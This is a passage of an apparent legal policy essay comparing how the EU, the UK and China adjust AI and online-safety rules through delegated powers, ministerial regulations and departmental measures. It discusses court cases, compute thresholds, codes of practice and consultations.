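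Kolt and colleagues observe that the Act does not specify what information should lead the Commission to change the list. The review partly fills this gap by requiring a "demonstrable and comparable risk", not merely a new technology or public concern. This protects companies from hasty additions, but it hinders the early action that Kolt and colleagues recommend, because a risk is easiest to demonstrate after people have been harmed.

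### Raising the computing threshold

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. That threshold is a tenth of the one in President Biden's 2023 order. The developer must then test the model for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission must amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

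Suppose the Commission wanted to raise the threshold to 10^26. It would first have to gather evidence and write a draft, a stage with no minimum duration. It would consult the national experts and normally publish the draft for four weeks of public comment. The commissioners would then adopt the text and send it to Parliament and the Council, which would have three months to object. Parliament can block it with a majority of all its members, and the Council with a qualified majority of governments. If neither blocked it, the Commission would publish the act in the EU's Official Journal, and it would normally take effect 20 days later.

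The process therefore takes at least four and a half months after the draft is ready, or about four if the act takes effect as soon as it is published. Either institution can extend the objection period by another three months. If both announce early that they will not object, the wait could fall to a few weeks. Some EU laws let the Commission bring an urgent delegated act into force at once and hear objections afterwards, but the AI Act has no such clause.

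It is less clear that the Commission should raise the threshold. Article 51 lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to revise it, but they support opposite changes. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper, so more ordinary models exceed the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Better algorithms let a developer get a dangerous capability from less computing power, which is a reason to lower it.

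*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. An internal note had listed the review among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The threshold appears not to have changed by December.

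The delay does less damage than it might because the Act allows exceptions to the threshold. The Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below it. The developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in its account of the Commission's guidelines. An outdated threshold therefore mainly creates work for the companies that have to make this argument and the officials who have to answer it.

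A company or government would struggle to force the Commission to update the AI threshold, because the duty to do so applies only "when necessary", which leaves the timing largely to the Commission. In 2015 Sweden won a case against the Commission for failing to adopt delegated acts on chemicals that disrupt hormones, but the law in that case had set a deadline, which the Commission had missed by two years.

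### Essential elements and the *Meroni* doctrine

In 2012, the Court of Justice enforced the treaty rule against delegating a law's "essential elements" in a case about patrols at sea. The Council had adopted rules on stopping and searching ships, and on where to take people rescued from them, under a power to supplement the EU's border code. Parliament sued, and the Court annulled the rules. It held that they involved political choices and could interfere so seriously with people's rights that only the legislature could make them.

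The power to change the computing threshold is fairly safe under this test, because the legislature itself defined systemic risk and set the duties that follow from it, and the threshold only creates a presumption. But a threshold of 10^30, which no developer has come near, would free every existing model from that presumption. A court might well decide that the Commission had changed the policy while claiming only to update a figure.

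The 2026 amending law requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by August 2027 specifying when makers of certain products, such as medical devices, may skip some of the AI Act's high-risk duties because other EU laws protect people equally well. The legislature set conditions, including that the overall level of protection must not fall. Deciding whether two sets of safety rules are equivalent takes more judgement than changing a number, so these acts are more likely to be challenged in court than a change to the threshold. Unlike changes to the threshold, they have a deadline, so the Swedish precedent would apply if the Commission missed it.

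Separate case law limits the transfer of power to bodies outside the Commission. In the 1950s, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian company, challenged its bill and won in 1958. The Court held that the executive could delegate clearly defined tasks under its supervision, but not a wide discretion to make policy, because that would shift responsibility to a body other than the one named in the treaty.

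The Court applied this more generously in a 2014 case about short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The United Kingdom challenged a law that let the EU's securities agency ban the practice when it threatened financial stability. The Court upheld the power because the law set precise conditions, required the agency to consult other bodies, and made its bans temporary and subject to judicial review. By the same reasoning, the legislature could probably create an AI agency with power to suspend a dangerous model for three months, but not one with power to take "any measure it considers useful".

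The AI Office largely avoids this problem because it is part of the Commission. The European Parliament and Council gave it more power in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but they also set detailed conditions for inspections and fines. The Office may not use a more general power to avoid those conditions.

*Meroni* raises a harder question about technical standards. Private bodies write these standards, and a company that follows an officially recognised one is presumed to meet the matching duty in the Act. These bodies therefore help decide what counts as adequate human oversight or an acceptable error rate. The Commission can answer that it requests each standard, checks the result and leaves companies free to comply in other ways. The Court gave this answer some support in 2016, when it treated a construction standard as part of EU law partly because the Commission had supervised its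 development.

No one is reported to have asked the EU courts to annul the AI Act or any measure made under it, partly because the Commission has adopted few binding measures and partly because its guidelines are hard to challenge directly. In a 2021 case brought by French banks, the Court held that no one could seek the annulment of non-binding guidelines, although a national court could ask it whether they were valid. So a company would usually have to wait for a dispute in which the guidelines mattered.

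### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act's most substantial use of soft law so far is the code of practice for general-purpose models, published on 10 July 2025. It was due by 2 May, and the duties it explains took effect on 2 August, so companies had about three weeks to study the final text. Independent experts led the drafting, and around a thousand participants commented. Two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to those with systemic risk. Under it, developers write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, test each model against that level and report serious incidents.

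OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that signs can use the code to show that it meets its duties, but signing does not create the legal presumption of compliance that following a recognised standard would. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. The Commission was pointing developers to the code instead, so the code now fills much of the role that the Act set out for standards.

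Critics object that this gives companies and officials a role that belongs to the legislature. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, complained that model developers had their own workshops with the drafters while other participants had much less access. In March 2025, several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that a draft of the code made it optional to assess some risks, including those to fundamental rights. They argued that the drafters were narrowing a text the legislature had already agreed.

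The main reply is that the code cannot change the law. A developer can follow the code and still break the Act, or comply without signing it, as Meta says it will. The Commission can also reject an inadequate code and write binding rules itself through an implementing act. The legislature could not have specified how to test a model for help with biological weapons in a statute meant to last for years. The companies know the most about such tests, so a code written without them would probably have been worse.

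This reply is convincing on technical questions, such as how to secure a model's weights. It is less convincing on which risks developers must assess, because that choice determines whom the Act protects. The final code requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers have more discretion over whether other risks, such as those to fundamental rights, are serious enough to count as systemic. A delegated act on this question would at least have gone before Parliament.

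The 2026 amending law reduced outside scrutiny further. Under the original Act, the Commission could approve a code and make it valid throughout the EU by adopting an implementing act, which required a vote by the national committee. The European Parliament and Council removed this step, reasoning that codes have little legal effect. The Commission now consults a board of national representatives and publishes its own assessment. Outdated codes are therefore easier to replace, but if companies treat a code as the standard in practice, its limited legal effect is a poor reason to check it less.

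### Why postponing the high-risk duties took a new law

The duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the standards that would have explained them were not ready. The Commission had requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that date and then a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also late, and were still in draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. Many national governments had not set up the authorities meant to enforce the rules.

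The Commission could not change the starting dates by delegated act, because they were set in Article 113 and the Act gave it no power to amend them. The Act does let it write "common specifications" by implementing act when standards are late, which could have filled part of the gap, but those were delayed too. Nor could the Commission safely suspend the rules by promising not to enforce them, as President Trump did with the TikTok statute. The EU's treaties require it to see that EU law is applied, and national authorities would enforce most of the high-risk duties, so they might still have acted against a company that relied on an informal promise.

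The Commission therefore proposed an amending law on 19 November 2025. It originally wanted the duties to begin six months after it confirmed that enough standards and guidance were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. A flexible start date made sense because no one knew when the standards would be finished. But it would also have let the Commission decide when the central part of the Act took effect, and companies could not have planned around a date that depended on the Commission's announcement.

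Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The duties for Annex III uses now begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned, and those for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Developers of image, video and text generators that were already on the market got four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to mark their output as artificial.

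Parliament voted for the law on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* records that it took effect on 27 July. That was 250 days after the proposal and six days before the original deadline, which is fast for EU legislation; the AI Act itself took more than three years. A delegated act might not have been much faster if either institution had used the full six months to object. The difference between the two routes was smaller than one would expect from the usual argument that legislatures are slow, because the institutions broadly agreed and had a deadline to meet.

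Even so, companies spent those eight months preparing for duties that might not begin in August. Giving the Commission a narrow power to postpone them once, by no more than a year and subject to the usual right to object, would have settled the matter sooner. The risk is that the companies that lobbied for the delay could have pressured the Commission alone, without having to persuade Parliament in public.

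The delay did not satisfy those who think the duties themselves are too heavy. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gained time. This criticism is a little unfair, since the law also added new bans and exemptions, but it is right about the main problem, the unfinished standards. In October 2026, all but one of the requested standards were still in development. If they are late again, the Commission will have to ask Parliament and the Council for another law, because the new dates are as fixed as the old ones.

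## The United Kingdom: ministers' powers to amend online safety law

In April 2026 the British Parliament passed two acts that let ministers extend the Online Safety Act 2023 by regulation, one covering AI chatbots and the other children's use of online services. Both houses must vote in favour of these regulations, whereas the European Commission's changes to the AI Act take effect if nobody objects.

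Regulations are easier to overturn than statutes, and the difference is unusually large in Britain. Courts there cannot strike down an act of Parliament. A judge can formally declare that an act breaches human rights, but the act stays in force unless Parliament or a minister changes it. Courts can, however, quash regulations on the usual grounds of judicial review, even if both houses voted for them.

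### How Parliament examines regulations

Regulations under the affirmative procedure need advance approval by both houses, while those under the more common negative procedure stand unless one house annuls them. In their *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the Home Office and two other departments proposed the affirmative procedure for the chatbot power because it was a Henry VIII power and because the regulations would decide which companies had new duties. They kept the negative procedure for a list of the kinds of online service that must preserve a child's data after the child dies, because Parliament had already set those duties and the list would only set out which services they covered.

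Rejections are rare under either procedure. The House of Lords has a particular difficulty because its rejection of regulations is final, whereas the House of Commons can eventually override it on most bills. Earlier in 2023 the Lords rejected a government amendment to a public order bill that would have made it easier for the police to restrict protests. The government then put much the same change into regulations, which both houses approved that June.

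### Liberty's case against the protest regulations

The Public Order Act 1986 lets the police impose conditions on a march or assembly that may cause "serious disruption to the life of the community". Knowingly breaking the conditions is an offence. In 2022 Parliament gave the home secretary a Henry VIII power to make regulations "about the meaning" of that phrase. Under the June 2023 regulations, a physical obstruction counted as serious disruption if it was a "more than minor" hindrance to people's daily activities.

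Liberty, a civil liberties group, went to court eight days after the regulations took effect. According to Liberty, a cross-party committee had called the regulations the first attempt to use a Henry VIII power to make a change that Parliament had already rejected in a bill. The High Court ruled for Liberty in May 2024, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision on 2 May 2025 in *The National Council for Civil Liberties, R (on the application of)* (2025).

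The government's lawyers argued that seriousness comes in degrees, so a power to define it must let the minister set the threshold. In their view, any definition was lawful if the word could have that meaning. Lord Justice Underhill held that "serious" could not have the meaning the regulations gave it, because it implies a high threshold and "minor" implies a low one. The regulations were therefore ultra vires. He would have read the power narrowly even if the words had been more flexible, because the 1986 act balanced a fundamental right against the interests of other people, and Parliament was unlikely to have let a minister shift that balance by regulation. Courts also read Henry VIII powers restrictively when their scope is in doubt, because Parliament examines regulations much more briefly than bills and cannot amend them.

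The Public Order Act 2023 gave the government's case some support, because in it Parliament had itself defined serious disruption to include some disruption that was "more than minor". Underhill answered that Parliament may give a word an unusual meaning in its own acts, but that this does not show it meant to let a minister do the same. The wording was therefore void in the regulations, even though it was valid in the act.

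Liberty lost its procedural argument on appeal. The home secretary had asked police bodies for their views but not anyone who represented protesters, and the High Court thought this unfair. The court's *Liberty v Secretary of State for the Home Department press summary* (2025) explains that the appeal judges saw it as a sensible request for advice from the people who would apply the rules, which did not oblige her to hear the other side. A fuller consultation would not have saved the regulations, because the fault was in their content.

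### Wikimedia's case against the category thresholds

The Online Safety Act imposes its heaviest duties on "Category 1" services, but Parliament left it to regulations to define them. The Act required Ofcom, the communications regulator, to research how posts spread and advise the minister, who then had to set thresholds based on numbers of users and features of the service. Under the regulations of February 2025, a service qualifies if it has an algorithm that affects how users encounter each other's posts and either more than 34 million monthly UK users, or more than 7 million and a way to share posts.

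Ministers intended Category 1 for services where posts can go viral and influence public debate. Wikipedia does not work that way, but about 26 million people in the UK use it each month, and its volunteer moderators have a tool that sorts new pages by algorithm. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts the encyclopedia, feared that the size of its audience and this tool would put Wikipedia in Category 1. Wikipedia would then have to let users filter out contributors who had not verified their identity, which makes little sense for an article that many anonymous volunteers have edited. To stay out of the category, it might have had to turn away about three quarters of its UK readers.

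In *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), Mr Justice Johnson of the High Court dismissed the challenge. The foundation's main argument was that the minister had ignored the difference between an algorithm central to a service and one that only a few moderators use. But the Act required him only to "take into account the likely impact" of users and features on how content spreads. Johnson called this duty "pitched at a high level of generality", and held that it did not require the minister to consider every way an algorithm might operate. Officials had in any case told the minister that the thresholds might cover Wikipedia, and he had decided not to seek more advice.

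The foundation also called the thresholds irrational because they could cover sites where nothing goes viral. Johnson accepted this, but held that a minister may prefer a broad rule to a finely tuned one, and that nobody had produced a worked-out alternative. He acknowledged that Parliament could have let the regulator pick the services one by one, since there would probably be fewer than 20, but it had required general thresholds instead. A minister who had doubts about the regulations in 2024 reluctantly approved them, writing that "our hands are largely tied by the constraints of the Act".

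Johnson did not decide whether the regulations breached the right to free expression, because neither side had asked him to rule on whether Wikipedia was in Category 1. But he warned that his judgment did not give Ofcom and the minister "a green light" to significantly impede Wikipedia's operations. The foundation could sue again if Ofcom wrongly put Wikipedia in the category. If Ofcom's decision was correct but meant Wikipedia could not continue to operate, the minister might have to amend the regulations or exempt Wikipedia.

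Although the foundation lost, the case led Ofcom to rethink its approach to proportionality and postpone its register of categorised services to mid-2026, as Figueiredo (2025) reported in *Platforms won't know UK online safety obligations until mid-2026 under new plan*. On 10 July 2026 Ofcom told the foundation that Wikipedia was not currently in Category 1. A statement in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, attributed this to "a novel reading of the law". Wikipedia remains on a watch list, according to PPC Land's *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 status but stays on Ofcom watch list* (2026).

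By then the Online Safety Act was more than two and a half years old, and many of the most significant extra duties still could not begin without codes of practice. Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* describes the delay as unsurprising, because Parliament had left many of the hardest questions for later. Delegating those questions let Parliament pass the Act sooner, but companies had to wait longer to learn what it required.

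### The two powers of 2026

The chatbot power followed a scandal over Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which people used to make sexualised images of women and children. Ofcom admitted it lacked the power to deal with the tool. The Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the live internet or let users share content with each other, but generally not those that answer only from their underlying model. On 2 March 2026 the government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already at a late stage in the House of Lords.

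That bill became law at the end of April and added section 216A to the Online Safety Act. The minister can now extend the Act to any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, but only to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI to commit or facilitate the Act's priority offences. Companies that break the rules could face fines of up to 10 per cent of their global revenue, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026).

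The *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* added section 214A, which lets the minister require online services to keep out children below a chosen age or restrict what they can do. The section's examples include limits on how long and at what times of day children can use a service, and restrictions on contact from strangers. Peers had wanted the statute itself to keep under-16s off certain services, but the government preferred a broader power to decide later (DLA Piper, 2026). The act also lets the minister raise the age at which children can consent to online services processing their data from 13 to as high as 16.

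Parliament set deadlines for the first regulations under section 214A. The minister had three months to report on progress and must put a draft before Parliament within 12 months of that report. A minister who misses the 12-month deadline must explain why and then has six more months. The government says it would use this extension only in serious, unforeseen circumstances, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government commits to introducing social media restrictions for children* (2026), but the act does not contain that condition or set a deadline for the explanation. On 15 June the government announced age restrictions for social media, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced age restrictions*. It had said it intended to put the regulations before Parliament by the end of 2026.

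Ministers have moved more slowly on chatbots, although they had told Parliament that the power would let them "move quickly" instead of "waiting for another suitable bill". The government opened a seven-week consultation on 8 December, more than seven months after the bill became law. The consultation, announced in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), is on bringing more chatbots under the duties on illegal content. Both houses will still need to vote on the regulations after the consultation.

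### Objections and ministers' replies

Many critics supported the aims but objected to the method. Lorna Woods, a law professor at Essex University, said the changes amounted to about a third of the Online Safety Act, which Parliament had spent years negotiating (Yan, 2026, *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*). The Hansard Society pointed out that the proposed chatbot power would let ministers amend any provision of the Act, as long as the change was connected with reducing the specified risks. It wants closer scrutiny of the most important regulations.

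Peers raised similar concerns on 18 March 2026. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), a peer who belongs to no party complains of "Henry VIII powers, to the power of 10" and of how poorly the government had explained its recent online safety regulations. The debate also included a demand for something like the super-affirmative procedure, in which a minister publishes a draft and considers Parliament's comments before the final vote. This would have partly made up for Parliament's inability to amend regulations, but would probably have taken a few months longer. Ministers thought the ordinary affirmative procedure was enough.

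The Lords committee that checks whether bills delegate too much power had little time to consider the last changes to the children's bill. UK Parliament lists two government memoranda on delegated powers dated 27 April, two days before the bill became law. Only one MP raised the dangers of such open-ended powers, according to Rights for Children's campaign page *Last-Minute Powers*.

Ministers replied that they did not yet have the evidence to write detailed duties for chatbots into the bill. They also said that Parliament could predict how they would use the power, because it covered only illegal content and crime and because the new duties would resemble existing ones. Elena Martellozzo, a criminologist at Middlesex University, agreed in Yan's report that the powers were not necessarily "a blank cheque".

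The point about evidence is a good reason to postpone decisions on technical duties, such as how a developer should test a chatbot, but a weaker reason to leave open whether these chatbots should be covered at all. Parliament could have settled that in a clause or two. That spring it wrote specific rules on closely related problems in the same crime act, which banned the supply of "nudification" tools and gave platforms 48 hours to take down intimate images shared without consent.

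Woods also thought the choice of bill had distorted the policy. An amendment to a crime bill had to concern illegal activity, so it could not deal with chatbots that harm people's mental health or encourage addiction without breaking any law.

### What the wording allows

That limit would matter in court. In Liberty's case, Parliament had used a word with a fairly definite meaning to limit what the regulations could contain, and the home secretary exceeded that limit. In Wikimedia's case, the disputed words only required the minister to consider certain factors before deciding, so he could comply and still set imperfect thresholds.

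Section 216A sets a limit of the first kind. Regulations to stop chatbots from producing sexual images of children would plainly fall within that limit. But if a minister used the section to make chatbots cut short long conversations with lonely adults, a judge could quash the regulations as beyond the minister's powers, because the harm they addressed would usually have nothing to do with illegal content or crime.

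Ministers would find it much harder to exceed their powers under section 214A, because it covers any "risk of harm" to children and expressly mentions time limits. A company that objected to a curfew would probably have to rely on free expression or privacy instead. After Johnson's ruling, the company would also need to argue clearly that the regulations applied to it. The section is narrower in one respect, because ministers can use it to amend other acts only as a consequence of the new restrictions.

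Broad wording does not fully protect a minister's use of a power from legal challenge. The judges in Liberty's case quoted a textbook's warning that the more general the words of a Henry VIII power, the more likely it is that a use within their literal meaning is outside what Parliament intended. A minister could, for example, use section 216A to remove every social network's duties to protect free speech, arguing that this would help the networks delete illegal AI images faster. The literal words might cover this, but a court that resolves doubts against the minister probably would not allow it. Ministers could reduce the risk by asking Parliament for exactly the power they need, but in March 2026 the government did not yet know what its chatbot rules would say.

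## China: interim measures that courts cannot strike down

Since 2022 China has regulated AI mainly through ministry rules, which no Chinese court can quash, so the officials responsible have had almost no reason to worry about judges. In Britain, by contrast, a court can quash a minister's regulations even after both houses of Parliament have approved them.

### How a ministry makes a rule

Most Chinese AI rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which is also an office of the Communist Party's central leadership. Laws passed by the National People's Congress and its standing committee rank above the regulations of the State Council (the cabinet), which in turn rank above the rules of individual departments. A department's leaders adopt its rules at a meeting and its head signs them, without a vote in the legislature.

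The written limits on these rules look strict. Under the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), in China Daily's English text, a departmental rule must implement a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Without a basis in one of these, it may not reduce people's rights, add to their obligations or increase the department's own powers. Departments whose responsibilities overlap must issue a rule jointly or ask the State Council for a regulation, which is why six other agencies signed the 2023 rules on generative AI.

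The AI rules usually cite the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. All three predate ChatGPT, although legislators later added a short article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026. It is debatable whether a law on network security authorises duties about the accuracy of training data, or about people who grow too attached to a chatbot. American judges spent a decade on a similar question about broadband and a 1934 statute, but in China nobody can sue to have such a rule annulled.

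### Who can review a rule

The NPC Standing Committee's *Administrative Procedure Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) bars lawsuits against departmental rules. A company can still sue over a decision that applies a rule to it, such as a fine or a suspension. The court can cancel the decision for weak evidence, faulty procedure, excess of power or obvious unfairness. The decision normally stays in force during the case, though a judge may suspend it to prevent irreparable loss if this would not harm the public interest. The company can also ask the court to review lower-ranking documents that the decision relies on, but the statute excludes rules from this review.

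Judges can decline to apply a rule that conflicts with higher law, because they must decide cases on the basis of laws and regulations but only "refer to" rules. In a model case published by the Supreme People's Court in 2012, a Suzhou court had cancelled a salt trader's penalty because it rested on a provincial government's rule that went beyond national law. A judge could in theory treat an AI rule the same way, but the rule would still bind everyone else.

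Courts have also enforced the AI rules in private disputes. In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI company liable for letting users generate pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, partly because the company lacked the complaints channel and labels that the 2023 rules require.

The legislature's standing committee can annul a State Council regulation, but not a departmental rule. NPC Observer's *State Council Modernizes Mechanism for Overseeing Local Lawmaking and Administrative Rulemaking* (2024) describes the committee's oversight of such rules as indirect. The committee can still apply pressure. China Daily reports that the committee's reviewers urged departments to abolish notices that residents had complained were collective punishment.

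The State Council has the power to change or annul a departmental rule. Departments must file each rule within 30 days, and the Ministry of Justice reviews it. Companies and citizens can also request a review. In 2023 the ministry found 75 problematic texts, 23 of them rules by departments or local governments, which were then corrected. Since November 2024 it has had to examine every new filing, normally within two months, and check whether a rule's measures fit its purpose, which resembles part of the proportionality test that European and Indian judges use. But the ministry must also check that the rule follows the Party leadership's "major decisions and plans", and it does not have to publish its reports. This review probably does little to constrain a regulator that is itself a Party office.

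### From draft to force

The table shows how long the main measures on AI-generated content and chatbots took.

| Measure | Public draft | In force | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep synthesis provisions | 28 January 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 347 |
| Interim Measures for generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 126 |
| Labelling measures | 14 September 2024 | 1 September 2025 | 352 |
| Interim measures on human-like services | 27 December 2025 | 15 July 2026 | 200 |

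Two of the four Chinese rules took nearly a year, longer than the 250 days the EU needed to amend the AI Act by ordinary legislation. China's rules have kept up with the technology more because each covers a narrow subject and the CAC keeps issuing new ones than because each is made quickly.

"Deep synthesis" means generating or altering text, voices, music, images or virtual characters by computer. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's survey of the rules (解, 任 and 周, 2026), explains that services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people must file their algorithms with the government. The 2025 measures added detailed requirements to attach visible labels and metadata to synthetic content, as India's rules did a year later. Platforms must also flag uploads as confirmed AI content if they find metadata, possible if the user declares it, and suspected if they find only technical traces.

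The CAC and three other agencies issued the labelling measures by notice, not by signed order. The measures therefore seem to be a lower-ranking type of document, which a court can examine in a case about a penalty. If the court found them unlawful, it could refuse to rely on them and recommend changes, but it could not annul them. Chinese courts have often avoided even this limited review.

The newest measures cover AI companions. Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw the draft as a significant expansion because it dealt with addiction and psychological harm as well as forbidden content. It also warned that much would depend on whether the rules covered only companions or nearly all chatbots. The draft applied to any service that imitated a human personality and interacted with people emotionally. The final text, translated in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), requires "continuous"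 emotional interaction, which should exclude most ordinary assistants. Two Chinese academics still find the definition unclear in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026). They want the rules to list examples and to separate the duties of companies that serve users directly from those of their suppliers.

Ten departments also issued measures on the ethical review of AI, which took effect on 2 April 2026, the day they were published (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*). The CAC was consulting on rules for digital humans at about the same time.

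"Interim" has no fixed meaning here. Under the Legislation Law, a local government that issues a stopgap rule because it cannot wait for its people's congress must ask the congress to take over after two years. The law sets no such limit for ministries, and the 2023 measures have now been in force for more than three years.

### What public comment changed in 2023

The CAC published its draft on generative AI a little over four months after the launch of ChatGPT and took comments for a month. The draft (*Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) set requirements no developer could meet. Providers had to be able to "ensure" that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse, and whatever a model generated had to be "true and accurate". If a model produced forbidden content,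 the provider had three months to retrain it so that it would not do so again.

The final text requires "effective measures" to improve the quality of training data and the accuracy of output. Slaughter and May noted at the time that this changed the test from results to conduct. A developer that trains on billions of web pages can show that it filtered them, but not that they are all true. The CAC also dropped the three-month deadline, although providers must still promptly stop and remove illegal content, and report it. According to Library of Congress (2023), the final text no longer declares providers responsible for the legality of their data sources, though they must still use lawful ones.

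It was unclear whether the draft applied to research, because its Chinese wording could cover anyone who developed a generative model or only those who offered one to the public. The final measures expressly exclude companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. A hospital can therefore build a model for its own staff without following these measures. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) points out that the scope of the earlier deep synthesis rules was much less clear.

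The draft required every service offered to the public to pass a security assessment. The final text limits this requirement to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, trace several of the changes to comments from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime and from research institutes tied to the industry ministry. The CAC approved its version on 23 May, 13 days after comments closed, so it either worked very fast or had begun revising earlier.

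The changes were less favorable to users. The draft had banned providers from profiling people based on what they typed, but the final version omits the ban. It also extends to users the duty to uphold "core socialist values", which the draft had imposed on providers.

For breaches that no statute covered, the draft allowed fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000) and the suspension or termination of a service. The final text drops the fines and keeps suspension, a change that a court elsewhere might have questioned. When a department has no statute to rely on, China's Administrative Penalty Law lets it set warnings, public criticism and limited fines, but does not mention suspension. Officials could reply that a suspension corrects a problem and is not a penalty. No judge can settle this in the abstract, so a court could rule on it only after a company had been suspended.

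### Why there is still no AI law

The State Council listed a draft AI law among its priorities in May 2023, according to Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023). Three years later, the legislature promised only to step up research on AI law, MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026) reported. The State Council then included faster work on comprehensive AI legislation in its 2026 agenda (MLex, *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*, 2026). When the state planning agency held a press conference in November, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China would speed up the legislation but still had no national AI law.

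Neither deadlock in the legislature nor a shortage of drafts explains the delay. The same work report in March said the legislature had adopted 24 of the 40 proposals it reviewed over the previous year, including six new laws. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had written a model AI law by 2023.

The other explanations are partly guesswork. Chinese lawmakers often prefer to test a policy in lower-ranking rules first. The Legislation Law describes a formal version of this, in which the legislature lets the State Council regulate a subject, then passes a law once practice has tested the regulation and conditions are "ripe". In AI, conditions change too quickly to be judged ripe. The government also wants the industry to grow, and a law would fix duties that it may later want to relax. A comprehensive law would also have to decide which agency is in charge, while joint rules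 let several agencies share the work. The current arrangement suits the agencies because the existing rules already give them most of the control they need.

### What takes the place of a court

Consultation has had real effects. When the standing committee is considering a bill, the Legislation Law requires that the public be informed about the opinions collected. But the law leaves the procedure for departmental rules to the State Council, and outsiders usually have to infer from the final text whose comments influenced it.

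Experts have the most influence over technical standards. In 2024 a national standards committee published security requirements for generative AI that developers use when preparing their filings. A model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden test questions, and no more than 5 per cent of another set that it ought to answer. The limit on wrongful refusals gives users some protection against excessive blocking, a protection that India's takedown rules lack. But regulators decide which questions belong in each set.

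Much also depends on whom the agencies choose to pursue. Sun and Zeng note that by 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the generative AI measures took effect, eleven companies had completed their filings and "received approval" to offer their services to the public. The filing requirement therefore works much like a licensing requirement. The measures also let the CAC arrange for other agencies to block access to foreign services.

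The agencies also enforce the rules in campaigns. People's Daily Online's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that one campaign had removed more than 5.61 million items by early September and dealt with over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. Its targets included impersonation and harm to minors, which most governments would want to stop, but also "false information" and "vulgar" content. The totals do not show how much of the removed content was fraud and how much, if any, was satire.

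### Quick correction and weak protection

Defenders of this system can point out that in 2023 the CAC withdrew an impossible duty about three months after proposing it, and no company had to sue. India's ministry, by contrast, left its fact-check rule unchanged while it fought the case in court. The CAC has also added rules whenever a gap appeared. The 2023 measures offered little guidance on AI agents or emotional chatbots, as IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, notes, and rules for these followed in 2026. A government that expects lawsuits may hesitate to issue a rule it knows is provisional.

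This is a good argument for consultation and narrow rules, but a weaker one for preventing courts from overturning rules. India's ministry corrected its draft on AI-generated media about as quickly, even though Indian courts can strike down its rules. China's corrections also came before the rules took effect, and mostly helped companies with enough influence to be heard.

Companies that fail to persuade the regulator have few good options. They can sue over a suspension, but they need the same officials to approve their next product, much as Anthropic did in June 2026. Many will do more than a rule requires. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Китай ужесточает контроль над ИИ* (2026) reported on 7 July that China's largest developers had begun switching off their AI characters, a week before the companion measures took effect. Some of those characters may have been harmful, but developers could also have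 switched them off out of caution because the definition was unclear.

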